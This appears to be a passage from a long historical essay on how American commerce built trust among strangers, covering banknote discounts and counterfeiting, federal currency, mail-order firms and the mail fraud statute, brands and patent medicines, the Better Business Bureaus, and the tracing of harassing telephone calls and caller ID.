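It is unclear how much the stereotype harmed Jewish merchants. The historian David Gerber, who studied Buffalo, argued that it cut them off from ordinary credit and made them borrow from relatives. Tulchinsky found no evidence that it seriously held back Jewish businesses in Montreal, and noted that Scottish and American merchants there also relied on family money. But his evidence comes largely from the agency's reports on people already in business, which would reveal little about suppliers who read an entry and refused to sell. The agency was meant to replace guesses based on a stranger's group with a record of his own conduct, but its reports on Jewish merchants often included those guesses.

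### Banknotes as promises from strangers

A shopkeeper who accepted a banknote was also relying on a stranger's promise. Before the Civil War, banks with state charters printed their own notes, and the federal government issued no competing paper currency. The issuing bank promised gold or silver to anyone who brought a note to its counter. According to Gorton (2013), in *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking*, about 1,500 currencies circulated at any one time. Because banks issued several denominations and designs, there were more than ten thousand kinds of note by 1860, according to the publisher's account of Mihm (2007), *A Nation of Counterfeiters*.

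The shopkeeper had to judge whether the bank could pay and whether the note was genuine. Brokers helped with the first question. They bought notes issued by distant banks at a discount and carried or sent them back to be exchanged for gold, and newspapers began to print their rates. These lists grew into specialist papers called banknote reporters, which usually came out monthly. One published in Philadelphia covered 3,089 banks. A New York shopkeeper who saw that notes from a certain Boston bank stood at a 5 per cent discount might accept a ten-dollar note for $9.50 worth of goods.

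Discounts also gave new banks an incentive to redeem their notes reliably. Gorton's *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (1996) studied banks that issued notes for the first time between 1838 and 1860. Their notes traded at larger discounts than those of established banks, and the extra discount shrank as a bank survived and kept redeeming its notes.

Suppose an old bank's notes trade at a 1 per cent discount and those of a new bank in the same town at 3 per cent. A broker who buys notes with a face value of 1,000 dollars and redeems them at the bank for gold gains 10 dollars on the old bank's notes and 30 dollars on the new bank's. If the trip costs 20 dollars, only the new bank's notes are worth redeeming. The new bank's notes therefore come back quickly, and it has to keep enough gold to redeem them. A bank that does so year after year earns a smaller discount, which it would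 lose by printing more notes than it could redeem. Gorton credits this process with preventing widespread reckless note issue. He also found that note traders learned about new banks more precisely as the telegraph and the railway spread.

Later work complicates his account. Bodenhorn (2023), in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, used banks' holdings of one another's notes and a small broker's records to find that most notes stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them, and few travelled as far as 200 miles. Pricing models that assume notes travelled across the country may therefore need revising, and a typical shopkeeper probably saw far fewer than 1,500 currencies. The Cato Institute blames much of the discounting on laws that stopped American banks from opening branches. A bank with branches could redeem its notes in many towns, as Canadian banks did.

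Discounts did not protect people against forgery, because a good copy of a sound bank's note passed at the same price as a real one. Forging a bank's notes therefore became more profitable as the bank became more trustworthy.

### Why counterfeit detectors lagged behind forgers

Contemporaries guessed that 10 to 50 per cent of the currency was counterfeit, though this was probably an exaggeration, according to Early American Crime's *Counterfeiting in the Early United States*. From the 1830s, publishers sold pamphlets called counterfeit detectors, which listed known forgeries and described how to recognise them. More than eighty appeared before 1870, according to The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters*. One from 1864 was called *Heath's Infallible Counterfeit Detector at Sight*.

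A counterfeit detector could describe a forgery only after someone had caught it and the next issue had been printed. By the time that issue reached a country store, the forger could have moved on to another bank's notes. The pamphlets also helped forgers improve their copies, because some printed illustrations of notes and examples of real bank officers' signatures. The Historic New Orleans Collection concludes that counterfeiters benefited from them more often than merchants did.

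Checking was also slow. William Graham Sumner, a nineteenth-century historian of banking whom Gorton quotes, described a merchant examining a worn, dirty note for two or three minutes. The merchant thought dirt was a good sign because it suggested that many people had already accepted the note. He also held it up to the light to look for pinholes, because banks filed notes on pins and a note with many holes had passed through a bank many times. A shop that took sixty notes a day would need two hours to check them at two minutes each. Forgers could also add dirt and pinholes at almost no cost.

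In Herman Melville's novel *The Confidence-Man* (1857), an old man on a Mississippi steamboat checks a three-dollar note against a counterfeit detector. A genuine note should have a tiny goose hidden in the engraving, but he can't find one on his. His companion, who is probably a swindler, advises him to throw the detector away.

Someone who found a forged note had little reason to report it. If he handed it in he lost the money, and if he kept quiet he might pass it to the next customer. Genuine notes were so scarce in the Midwest that people knowingly accepted false ones, according to Blockworks' *How fake money built America*, which draws on Mihm's book. "This was a region that needed money," Mihm writes, "and counterfeiters provided it." A convincing forgery that everyone accepted worked about as well as a genuine note from a bank that was about to fail. Mihm compares counterfeiters with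 bankers throughout the book, since both put paper into circulation that depended on other people's confidence.

### Controlling who could issue notes

Congress took over the currency during the Civil War because the government needed money. The government began issuing its own notes, soon known as greenbacks, in 1861. The National Currency Act of 1863 and the National Bank Act of 1864 then created banks with federal charters. To issue notes, a national bank had to buy government bonds and deposit them with the Treasury. In return, the government gave it notes worth up to 90 per cent of the bonds' value, printed in standard designs with the bank's name. National banks had to accept one another's notes at face value.

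A national bank with 90,000 dollars of notes in circulation had about 100,000 dollars of bonds on deposit with the Treasury. If the bank failed, the Treasury redeemed its notes and could sell the bonds to recover the money. A shopkeeper in Ohio therefore no longer needed to know anything about a bank in Vermont to accept its notes.

State banks had little reason to give up their own notes, so in 1865 Congress imposed a 10 per cent tax, effective from 1866, on any state banknotes that a bank paid out. A bank that lent its notes at 6 or 7 per cent interest lost money if it paid the tax. State banknotes soon disappeared. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1869.

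In July 1865 the Treasury also set up the Secret Service to pursue counterfeiters. Before the Civil War, that job had fallen mainly to local police, and police in New York had little reason to pursue a forger who copied a Tennessee bank's notes. Federal agents could follow a gang across state lines and seize its printing plates, which kept it from printing thousands more notes.

Forgery continued for a while. The front page of Mendelson's National Bank Note Reporter for 1 January 1870 directed readers to a list of counterfeit greenbacks. But in 1911 a government survey found that only one dollar in 100,000 of the paper money in circulation was counterfeit. The lowest contemporary guess for the share before the war was 10 per cent. Even if the true share was only 1 per cent, it had fallen a thousandfold by 1911. The pre-war guesses are too rough for an exact comparison, and the standard designs,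 the tax and the policing were introduced so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

A counterfeit detector left the work of checking a note to whoever received it, who had the least time and skill and had to judge thousands of designs. After 1865 a few officials controlled the printing, and the public needed to know only a handful of designs. People still had to look at their money, but for most of them a look was now enough. The same choice arises today between detectors that try to recognise AI-made messages and provenance records that senders attach.

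Under federal control, the supply of national banknotes depended on how many bonds the banks held rather than on how much money trade needed, and farmers in the South and West complained for decades of a shortage of cash. Controlling the issue of notes also required a government strong enough to tax competing notes out of existence, which Congress had not attempted before the war.

State banks survived by offering checking accounts. A shopkeeper who took a check had to trust both the bank and the customer who had signed it, so checks spread first in cities, where it was easier to verify who a customer was. In 1853 New York's banks set up the first American clearing house to settle checks among themselves. Such associations also inspected their members and kept the results secret. Gorton argues that secrecy helped, because people will take bank money at face value only if they have no reason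 to examine the bank behind it, but that it also left banks open to runs when depositors became suspicious.

Congress had made every genuine dollar as good as any other, but no government could do the same for storekeepers. A wholesaler's risk depended on a particular storekeeper in Illinois and how his business was going that year. A supplier about to lend him several thousand dollars had good reason to spend a morning checking on him. Dun and Bradstreet remained rivals until 1933, when they merged into a firm that still sells credit reports.

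## Mail-order houses and packaged brands

A farmer who ordered trousers from Chicago usually had to pay before he saw them. He could not afford a credit report on the seller, as a wholesaler could on a storekeeper who owed him thousands of dollars. Aaron Montgomery Ward began asking farmers to buy on these terms in August 1872. His first catalogue was a single sheet listing 163 articles, according to Galvan's *Montgomery Ward's First Catalog* (2022). He had raised 1,600 dollars with two fellow employees after the Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed his earlier stock.

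Ward had worked in a country store in Michigan and then travelled the Midwest for city wholesalers, so he knew how much prices rose between Chicago and the farm. He planned to buy in bulk for cash and sell for cash at close to wholesale prices, without a shop or salesmen. The plan saved money partly by removing things people relied on to judge a seller, such as his premises and the opinions of neighbours who had bought there.

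### The Tribune's warning and its retraction

On 8 November 1873 the Chicago Tribune warned farmers about Montgomery Ward's mail-order firm in an article headed "Grangers, Beware!" Grangers were members of the Grange, a national farmers' organisation that bought supplies jointly. *Sowing the American Dream* (Blanke, 1996) describes the paper's reasons for suspicion. Ward offered a gold locket for $1.50 and ten yards of poplin for $1.75. He displayed no goods, employed no agents and took letters only through a post office box. The Tribune suspected that the firm was one man who kept whatever his dupes sent.

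The guess was wrong but reasonable. Ward had no shop, and a swindler could have printed the same price list. Ward looked just like the distant sewing-machine firm that could gain 50 dollars by sending an empty crate, with an expected loss of only 18 dollars.

On Christmas Eve the Tribune retracted the article as "grossly unjust". It now said Ward's prices were low because the firm bought in bulk and paid no shop rent, and it called the partners respectable. It pointed out that customers could refuse the goods without paying for them. The editors found it "difficult to see how any person can be swindled" on such terms.

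### Payment on delivery

These terms depended on the express companies, private carriers that moved parcels by rail. Ward gave the company a parcel with a bill attached, and the company carried it to the office nearest the customer. The customer either paid the agent and took the parcel home or refused it, and the agent then sent Ward the money or the parcel. Americans called this C.O.D., for "collect on delivery". Ward offered it for articles the firm thought suitable, according to rules quoted in *The Fine Print* (Broday, 2014). For goods sent by ordinary freight, a customer could send just enough to cover shipping, and Ward collected the rest through the customer's banker.

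Payment on delivery worked much like escrow, except that the third party, the express agent, held the goods until the customer paid instead of holding the money until the goods arrived. A firm that shipped an empty crate would earn nothing and still owe the shipping charge, so the gain from that fraud, g in the condition for honest dealing, became negative.

But it fell that far only if the customer could look inside the parcel before paying, since a box of sawdust can weigh as much as a box of goods. Ward's later rival Richard Sears therefore offered C.O.D. "subject to examination". In his 1894 catalogue he asked for a small sum in advance as a sign of good faith, according to the novelist Kristin Holt. Opening the parcel did not reveal a seam that would split in a month, but a firm gained much less from a bad seam than from an empty crate, and an expected loss of 18 dollars was enough to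 deter a fraud worth 15 dollars.

The advance payment protected Sears from customers who changed their minds. If carriage on the sewing machine cost 3 dollars each way, a refusal would cost the firm 6 dollars, more than half its profit on a sale. A deposit of 6 dollars would cover that loss, and the customer would be trusting a stranger with 6 dollars instead of 60. Payment on delivery also had practical limits. In Holt's account, express delivery suited people who lived near a railway town and ordered more than 5 dollars' worth of goods.

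### The Grange vouches for Ward

Farmers still had to decide whether an unknown firm was worth a trip to the express office, and many relied on the Grange. Ward spoke at a Grange picnic in Bloomington, Illinois, in the spring of 1872 and offered to put members up in Chicago for two nights if their county ordered $300 worth of goods. His early catalogues carried a long letter from Jerome Cobb, the purchasing agent for the Grange in Michigan, who said that he had visited the firm during some spare time in Chicago and examined its books. Cobb admitted that he had known the partners for some years, and he was also the uncle of Ward's wife.

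By early 1876 the catalogues carried endorsements from Oliver Kelley, a founder of the Grange, and other prominent members. According to the local history site Our Iowa Heritage, the Grange's mailing list turned the business around.

Unlike payment on delivery, the endorsement worked by raising p, the chance that word of a fraud spreads. A cheated member could complain at the next meeting, and the Grange could warn other branches. If that raised p from 0.2 to 0.6, cheating would cost the firm an expected 54 dollars in future trade, more than the 50 dollars it could gain by cheating. The firm would then do better to be honest even on prepaid orders.

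The Grange also vouched for its members to Ward, an arrangement he called "an affair of honor". He sent goods to Granges before they paid, asked them for up-to-date lists of members, and kept a blacklist of slow payers.

Blanke argues that Ward learned mail order from farmers, rather than teaching it to them as the familiar story has it. Farmers had been organising for years to buy directly at wholesale prices, and Ward adopted the methods of the Grange's purchasing agents. At first another Chicago house, Z. M. Hall, was better known among farmers. The *Prairie Farmer*, a farm newspaper, reported that Ward had a reputation for honesty but declined to recommend him, because it wanted Granges to rely on their own agents. In 1876 the National Grange turned away from central purchasing, which left more of the trade to private firms like Ward's.

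### Satisfaction or your money back

In 1875 Ward promised to refund customers who were not satisfied. Galvan calls this an industry first, but Blanke thinks Ward probably copied it from Field, Palmer and Leiter, a Chicago store where he had once been a clerk.

A swindler could print a money-back guarantee for nothing, since the promise was expensive only for a firm that customers could find again and that meant to stay in business. If one sewing machine in twenty came back and each return cost an honest firm 10 dollars, the guarantee would cost it 50 cents a sale. A firm whose machines all broke would have to refund 60 dollars on each. The guarantee was therefore some evidence of quality, but only once customers had reason to believe that the firm would still be there next year.

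The promise of a refund also made complaints clearer. When a customer said that a coat was badly made, the neighbours could not tell whether the customer was simply fussy. If the firm refused to pay a refund it had promised, they could see that it had broken its word without having to judge the coat.

Ward advised sceptics to begin with a small trial order, and customers' own experience then built much of their trust in the firm. Henry Griswold, a Grange activist, logged at least 34 orders from Ward between 1889 and 1904, spending more than $657. He ordered from Sears only once, buying a pair of trousers for $3.34. An Indiana man who traded with Ward for 28 years left the money from his produce with the firm's cashier so that nobody could rob him on the way home.

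The catalogue had grown to 238 pages by 1882, and sales had passed a million dollars by 1887. Some suppliers still did not trust Ward. By his own account, a New York firm once demanded cash in advance for a large order. His partner borrowed a $100,000 check from their bank, and they sent it with a letter regretting the supplier's "financial difficulties". Four days later the firm returned the check with an apology.

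### Country merchants and Sears

Local storekeepers had good reason to dislike the catalogues. They paid for premises and stock, and many gave customers credit until the harvest, which Ward refused to do. Some burned his catalogues in public, according to Our Iowa Heritage. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm equipment, also reports that rural retailers destroyed them.

The campaign seems to have helped Ward. One of his advertising managers said in 1898 that retailers' talk was among the firm's best advertising, because customers who had dealt with Ward knew it was untrue. The manager was not a neutral witness, but Blanke also quotes a Missouri farmer who resented a local newspaper's suggestion that only ignorant people bought by post. Gossip had kept village shopkeepers honest, but now they were spreading it about a competitor, and anyone who had placed a trial order could check it.

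Sears began selling by post in 1888, and by 1900 his firm and Ward's were the two greatest merchandisers in the world, according to The Henry Ford's *Rural America Shops by Mail* (2019). The Post Office made their business easier. It began experimenting with free delivery to farms in 1896 and made the service permanent in 1902, but by law parcels over four pounds still had to go by express company. It began carrying heavier parcels in January 1913 and handled about 300 million in the first six months. That summer it added its own collect-on-delivery service.

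### The mail fraud statute

Swindlers used the post too, and their victims rarely had an express agent to protect them. In 1866 Joseph Ware, the Post Office's solicitor, described a New York firm that mailed notices of a prize scheme to people in the countryside. When people who had sent money complained, the firm said it had never received the money or had already posted the prize, so the victims blamed the Post Office. Hardly any state had a law against taking money for a promise and then breaking it.

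In 1868 Congress banned the mailing of lottery circulars, but it removed the penalty from the bill before passing it. Postal workers were also reluctant to enforce the ban because an older law punished them harshly for unlawfully holding back letters, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*.

The mail fraud statute of 1872 carried a fine of up to 500 dollars, with or without up to 18 months in prison. It applied to anyone who devised a scheme to defraud that relied on starting a correspondence by post, and who then sent or collected a letter to carry it out. Judges were to base the punishment on how much the scheme had abused the Post Office. Abrams (2021), in *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes*, concludes from this wording and Ware's letter that Congress meant mainly to protect the post itself.

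Other evidence suggests that Congress wanted to protect the victims. John Farnsworth, who managed the bill in the House, said he wanted to stop "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions" from cheating innocent country people. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that a fraud had harmed the Post Office. Abrams's reading explains the odd wording better, but Congress may well have had both aims.

In the "green goods" swindle, a circular offered excellent counterfeit money at a bargain price, and buyers received a box of sawdust or green paper. Many victims kept quiet because complaining meant admitting that they had tried to buy counterfeit money, so the swindler had little to fear from gossip or the courts. Anthony Comstock, an anti-vice campaigner and postal inspector, still received more than 1,500 complaints in a year and a half. In 1889 Congress revised the mail fraud statute to name this fraud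 and much of its slang.

The statute still had a gap that might let a dishonest mail-order firm escape if it advertised in newspapers. In *United States v. Smith*, a judge threw out a charge because the accused had first reached his victim through a newspaper advertisement. In 1909 Congress removed both the requirement about opening correspondence and the instruction to weigh the abuse of the post. After that, using the mail to carry out a fraud was enough, and the maximum sentence was five years. Abrams found no sign that Congress noticed it had turned a law protecting the post into a general law against fraud.

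In 1937 postal inspectors carried out 6,249 fraud investigations, made 927 arrests and obtained 638 convictions, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1*. That is about one conviction for every ten investigations, though some of the convictions probably came from earlier years' cases. The number of frauds that inspectors never heard about is unknown.

If a mail-order cheat faced even that one-in-ten chance of conviction, on top of an expected 18 dollars in lost trade, the fine would have to be at least 320 dollars to outweigh a gain of 50 dollars. The 1909 statute allowed a fine of 1,000 dollars. But a swindler who took 50 dollars from each of a thousand farmers gained 50,000 dollars, so only prison was a serious threat. The Post Office could also issue a fraud order, which barred a firm from the mails and so cut off its money without waiting for a jury.

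### How a brand creates trust

Farmers who had never met Ward came to trust his name, and manufacturers wanted the same for their goods. *How Markets Produce Trust*, by the economist Daniel Klein (1997), explains how brands create this trust with the example of a motorist whose muffler falls off in the middle of Iowa. She can go to Joe's Auto Repair or to a branch of Meineke, a national chain. The mechanics at Joe's can see that she comes from another state and will not return. She will not return to that Meineke branch either, but she may need a repair elsewhere, and the parent company wants her to choose Meineke again.

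A branch owner who cheats a customer keeps the gain, while much of the loss falls on the parent company. Meineke therefore sends inspectors disguised as customers and handles complaints itself. The inspectors can deter cheating, as gossip did in the village, even when no customer ever comes back.

The same logic applies to packaged food. Grocers once sold crackers loose from a barrel. Suppose ten bakeries fill the barrels in a town, and whichever bakery made a customer's weekly crackers earns 1 cent from them. If bakeries value future profits as the village shopkeeper did, her later purchases are worth 9 cents. A bakery can save 2 cents on one week's crackers by using rancid fat. If she then gives up crackers, all ten bakeries share the 9-cent loss, and the guilty one loses less than a cent. If she buys the same named packet every week, its maker stands to lose the whole 9 cents, which is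 more than the 2 cents it would save.

A company has even more to lose from a bad product when it puts one name on many products, as Heinz, Armour and the National Biscuit Company did in the late nineteenth century. A customer who is disappointed by one may then stop buying the others. Klein points out that a shared name also helps a new product, since buyers can judge it by the older ones.

A name protects buyers only if its owner can stop other people from using it. Courts had long allowed a maker to sue a rival who passed off goods as the maker's own. Congress set up a national register of trademarks in 1870, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1879, holding that the Constitution's power over patents and copyrights did not extend to trademarks. Congress did not pass a law covering trademarks in ordinary trade between the states until 1905, so in the meantime makers relied on the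 courts. In 1899 the National Biscuit Company, which sold Uneeda crackers in a sealed packet, won an order against a rival selling "Iwanta" crackers in a similar one. Brand owners had a reason to pursue copies because they stood to win back sales, whereas a shopkeeper who reported a forged banknote lost the value of the note.

### Patent medicines and the 1906 Act

Some of the best-known brands in the country were worthless or harmful. Most "patent" medicines had no patent, and their makers kept the formula secret and protected the name. Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound carried her portrait on the label, and advertisements invited women to write to her for advice long after she died in 1883. In 1905 the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed a photograph of her gravestone. Peruna, which its makers sold as a cure for catarrh, was more than a quarter alcohol.

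A brand gives its owner a reason to be honest only when customers can tell that they have been cheated. Someone who drank a bottle of Peruna probably felt better for an hour and, in most cases, got well within a week or two, as they would have done without it. Buyers rarely detected the fraud, so p in the condition for honest dealing was close to zero, and the amount of future trade the maker had to lose hardly mattered. A famous name made the fraud more profitable because more people bought the bottle.

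Newspapers had financial reasons not to warn readers about patent medicines. The medicines supplied a significant share of the income of newspapers, magazines and advertising agencies, according to *American Better Business Bureaus, the Truth-in-Advertising Movement* (Balleisen, 2017). Some makers had advertising contracts that would lapse if the state passed a law restricting their medicines. *Collier's* magazine exposed these contracts in 1905, while its reporter Samuel Hopkins Adams was publishing a series on the medicines.

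Klein argues that brands and other voluntary arrangements can often make government regulation unnecessary. Patent medicines are hard to fit into that argument, since they had been through decades of competition and national advertising by the time Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906. The act barred false labels and made makers declare any alcohol, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs.

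In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2004), the economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap compared three explanations of why the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 passed. Using legislative histories and statistical evidence, they found some truth in each. Reformers wanted to reduce buyers' uncertainty about the quality of food and drugs. Some producers wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. Distillers of straight whiskey, for example, wanted to restrict what makers of blended whiskey could put on their labels. Muckraking journalists and their allies in the federal bureaucracy stood to gain from alarming the public, and their campaign influenced when the Act passed. According to Law and Libecap, none of these groups gained much, because they could not control the agency that enforced the Act or the courts that interpreted it.

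In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, holding that its ban on false labels covered a medicine's ingredients but not claims about what the medicine cured. The case concerned a product sold as a cancer treatment. Congress banned false claims of cures in 1912, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. The Act also did not cover newspaper advertisements.

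### The Better Business Bureaus

Starting in Minneapolis in 1912, advertising clubs set up "vigilance committees" to investigate false claims, partly because they feared that readers were losing trust in all advertisements. These committees became the Better Business Bureaus, which local businesses funded through subscriptions. Balleisen's *Private Cops on the Fraud Beat* (2009) traces their growth. In 1916 their national committee had two employees and a budget of $15,000. By the mid-1920s there were 43 local bureaus, and the network was spending almost a million dollars a year.

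A bureau sent paid shoppers, all women, to check whether stores sold what they advertised. If a store's advertisement was misleading, the bureau first spoke to the owner privately, and most owners agreed to change it. The Kansas City bureau reported 670 corrected advertisements in 1928. An owner who refused faced publicity, and newspapers might reject his advertising. The bureaus referred only one or two of every hundred justified complaints to prosecutors. Handling the rest themselves was fast and cheap. The whole Federal Trade Commission, which also enforced competition law, had only 450 employees in 1930.

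The bureaus also helped strengthen the law. By 1930, 43 states had adopted versions of a model statute, drafted by the advertising journal *Printer's Ink*, that made false advertising a crime. Courts rejected every libel suit that businessmen brought against the bureaus in these years, so the bureaus had much more freedom than the credit agencies had enjoyed.

It is hard to tell how much fraud the bureaus prevented. A study in the mid-1930s put the error rate in St. Louis store advertisements at only 2 per cent, but the bureaus themselves publicised that figure. Balleisen found that neither the bureaus nor the police ever estimated that annual losses from fraud had fallen during the 1920s. Swindlers who could no longer advertise in newspapers printed their own financial papers or moved to another town.

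The bureaus were much harder on outsiders than on the firms that paid for them. Balleisen found that they left most big corporations alone, apart from some large retailers. During the stock boom of the 1920s they warned investors about small promoters and told them to trust established bankers, some of whom were deceptively selling very risky Latin American bonds. In 1930 the New York bureau appointed Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, to its advisory board. He later went to prison for financial crimes. The National Association of Credit Men, a sister organisation that pursued fraudulent borrowers, gave disproportionate attention to Syrian and Jewish immigrants.

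The New York bureau also grew out of Wall Street's campaign against a state law to license brokers and vet new shares. Business leaders wanted tougher criminal penalties for fraud, which would fall mainly on people they regarded as swindlers, but they objected to an agency that could inspect everyone, including them.

Sears tested the bureaus' independence again between 1966 and 1968, when bureaus around the country found salesmen at many of its stores using "bait and switch", advertising a cheap vacuum cleaner and then pressing customers to buy a more expensive one. Sears executives repeatedly apologised and promised to stop it. The Chicago bureau collected extensive evidence but never challenged the company in public, and it was the Federal Trade Commission that did so in 1976.

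For more than half a century the bureaus had barred members from advertising their membership, in case customers took it for an endorsement. They dropped that rule in the early 1980s, as local bureaus looked for steadier income, and later began grading businesses from A to F. Balleisen reports allegations that members received excellent grades and many non-members received poor ones, whatever their record with customers.

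## The telephone: operators, caller ID and signed calls

A misleading advertiser had to print a name and address, so the Better Business Bureaus knew where to send their shoppers. Telephone callers don't have to give either, but this mattered little in the telephone's first decades, because an operator connected every call. Dialling removed the operator, and call signing, which now replaces part of what operators did, covers only about half of American calls.

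The first exchange that could link any subscriber to any other opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in January 1878, with 21 subscribers, according to *A Web Around the World, Part 6*. There were no telephone numbers. A caller picked up the telephone and told the operator whom he wanted, and the operator rang that person's bell and joined the two lines with a cable. The operator could find out whether they had finished only by listening in.

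The operator knew which line a call came from, and in a small town she probably knew the voice as well. She didn't vouch for callers, but anyone who wanted to harass a neighbour had to go through her. This kept the chance of being caught, p in the condition for honest dealing, fairly high.

The operator also had power that subscribers could not check. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, became convinced that the operators were misdirecting his calls. One of them was the wife of his main rival, and he believed she was sending his customers to her husband. He invented an exchange that needed no operator. The first one opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, with the promise of a "girl-less, cuss-less, and wait-less telephone".

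Telephone companies had a better reason to want automatic exchanges, since they needed about one operator for every 100 subscribers at busy times. Most callers still preferred to speak to a person, and automatic exchanges did not outnumber manual ones until the 1920s. In 1951 subscribers began to dial their own long-distance calls too. Telephone numbers had been introduced in 1879, partly so that operators had less to memorize. Now a caller needed only a number to reach a stranger, and nobody else had to know about the call.

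### Anonymous calls and the 1966 hearing

By early 1966 the Bell System, the AT&T companies that ran more than 80 per cent of the country's telephones, was receiving about 375,000 complaints a year about abusive calls. That figure prompted a Senate Committee on Commerce hearing in May, recorded in *Abusive and Harassing Telephone Calls* (1966). Hubert Kertz, an AT&T vice president, testified that such calls had been "no real problem" before the Second World War. He attributed the change to publicity or changing times, and to the growing number of telephones and people. Nobody had counted abusive calls before 1966, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from dialling.

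Many callers breathed into the telephone or shouted obscenities, but some pretended to be someone else. On 19 February 1966 a man claiming to be from the War Department rang Edna Klobe in Festus, Missouri. He told her that her son had been wounded in Vietnam and that she must go at once to a naval hospital in New York. She had a weak heart and kept the news from her husband to avoid worrying him. The Red Cross and her congressman took until 28 February to confirm that her son was unhurt.

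The man asked her for nothing. Kertz's company had analysed about 400 cases in which it knew the full story. About a third of the callers were mentally ill, another third were young people playing pranks, and the rest had quarrels over business, divorce, strikes or politics. Only the chance of being caught could deter such callers, as with Thompson, the watch thief.

The industry had been slow to raise that chance. The trade association for telephone companies outside the Bell System admitted in a bulletin that customers usually came away with the impression that "there's really nothing we can do". Yet the association's own witness testified that one manufacturer, Automatic Electric, had sold tracing equipment since 1935. Automatic Electric was Strowger's old company, which had replaced operators with automatic switching, and for three decades it had sold equipment that could partly make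 up for their absence.

### Tracing a call

In March 1966 New York Telephone set up an Annoyance Call Bureau staffed by four supervisors, and within five weeks it had received more than 1,000 complaints. A victim first kept a log for seven days, noting when each call came, how long it lasted and what the voice sounded like. The company also asked whether the family had recently been in the news for a wedding, a death or a promotion, since that might have made someone jealous. In the worst cases the bureau intercepted incoming calls and put them through only after getting the caller's number. The trade association's bulletin described a similar service in which an operator asked every caller for a name and number before connecting them. These services put an operator between caller and recipient again, as in 1878, but only for individual victims.

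Tracing a call was difficult because the caller controlled the connection. A victim who hung up did not break the circuit, according to Time's *The Telephone*, but the police could not trace the call once the caller hung up, so they used to tell women to keep him talking.

Kertz demonstrated the new equipment to the senators. The company put a small box with a switch on the victim's telephone. When an abusive call came, she flipped the switch, which sent an inaudibly high tone down the line and set off an alarm at the exchange. The switch also held the connection open after the caller hung up, so that a maintenance worker could trace it back through the switching equipment one piece at a time. The company could also mark the victim's line as faulty. The exchange then punched a card for every incoming call, as it did for any fault, recording both numbers and the time. To confirm a suspicion,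 the company could attach a pen register to the suspect's line. It marked every number he dialled on paper tape and, like the other devices, did not record what anyone said.

These methods identified a line rather than a person. Several households might share a party line, and a caller in a telephone booth would be gone before anyone arrived. Kertz told the senators about a man who harassed the business that had dismissed him, making 20 or 30 calls at 15 cents each before the company caught him.

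Small companies could trace calls too. Warren French's firm in the Shenandoah Valley of Virginia had 9,000 telephones. On a court order, it held the connection open while the sheriff sent one officer to the victim's house and another to the suspect's, so the officers could confirm the link themselves. French had received 24 orders in about two years, and the prosecutor had won three convictions. French said that complaints had grown rapidly while he had to tell people he could do nothing, and fell sharply once the local papers reported the convictions.

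Very few complaints across the Bell System ended that way. In March 1966 the companies received 46,023 complaints and 1,828 requests to identify a line. They identified 307 lines, and courts convicted 43 people. Far more often, victims changed their numbers (11,029 cases) or took them out of the directory (10,053 cases), though some may have done both.

The companies then increased their efforts, identifying 877 lines in November 1967, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Abusive and Harassing Telephone Calls* (1968). Convictions rose from 358 in 1965 to 1,105 in 1967, but that was still only about one for every 630 complaints. Average monthly complaints also rose, from 51,000 in 1966 to 58,000 in 1967. Kertz thought the companies' offers of help explained part of the rise, which is plausible because people seldom complain when they expect nothing to happen.

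The armed forces reported roughly 200 incidents of harassment against service families over about three years, mostly by telephone. Only one led to a punishment. The man punished had gone in person to a dead soldier's family, posed as a sergeant from the soldier's unit, and lived off them for a week.

### The 1968 law

Thirty-eight states had laws against abusive calls in 1966, and the other 12 passed them over the next two years. No federal law covered most calls that crossed a state line, and the Justice Department opposed one. AT&T estimated that only about 500 of the 375,000 annual complaints concerned interstate calls, but the FBI might have to investigate every complaint to identify them. Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island, who sponsored the federal bill, replied that in a small state like his a local call could easily cross a border, and that many callers would then be beyond the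 reach of the victim's state.

Congress passed *Public Law 90-299* (1968) that May. It set a penalty of up to 500 dollars, up to six months in prison, or both, for anyone who made an interstate call "without disclosing his identity" and with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass. It also covered obscene calls, repeated ringing, and knowingly letting others use one's telephone for such calls. It did not require telephone companies to identify callers. Convictions had already risen sharply under state statutes before the law passed, so the tracing equipment probably did more than the federal penalty.

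Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, one of the bill's sponsors, worried that exchanges would eventually use the equipment that had made the bill enforceable to keep a permanent record of who had called whom. He also feared that someone would one day combine that record with tax, military and birth records, and he asked for limits on the equipment.

### Caller ID

In 1987 New Jersey Bell proposed to show customers the number of an incoming call before they answered, information that its engineers had been extracting from punched cards. The number would appear on a small screen beside the telephone, and the service would cost $6.50 a month. A company spokeswoman compared it to seeing who was at the door, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Call Identification feature sparks invasion-of-privacy charges*. Victims of nuisance calls would no longer have to keep a log for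 a week and persuade a supervisor that their case was serious.

A quarter of New Jersey Bell's residential customers had paid for unlisted numbers, often because of unwanted calls. Caller ID now let any shop they rang see those numbers. The company cited a survey in which half of these customers had no objection, but 40 per cent were against it. The American Civil Liberties Union's New Jersey director predicted that people who feared being identified would stop reporting crime and child abuse, and the company suggested that they use a telephone booth.

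Raymond Makul, who represented the public in the case, pointed out that caller ID showed a number, not who was calling, so a friend might call from an unfamiliar number or a stranger from one that looked familiar. He argued that two other new features would do more against abuse. One let a customer bar a number from calling again, and the other recorded the last caller's number for the police without showing it to the victim.

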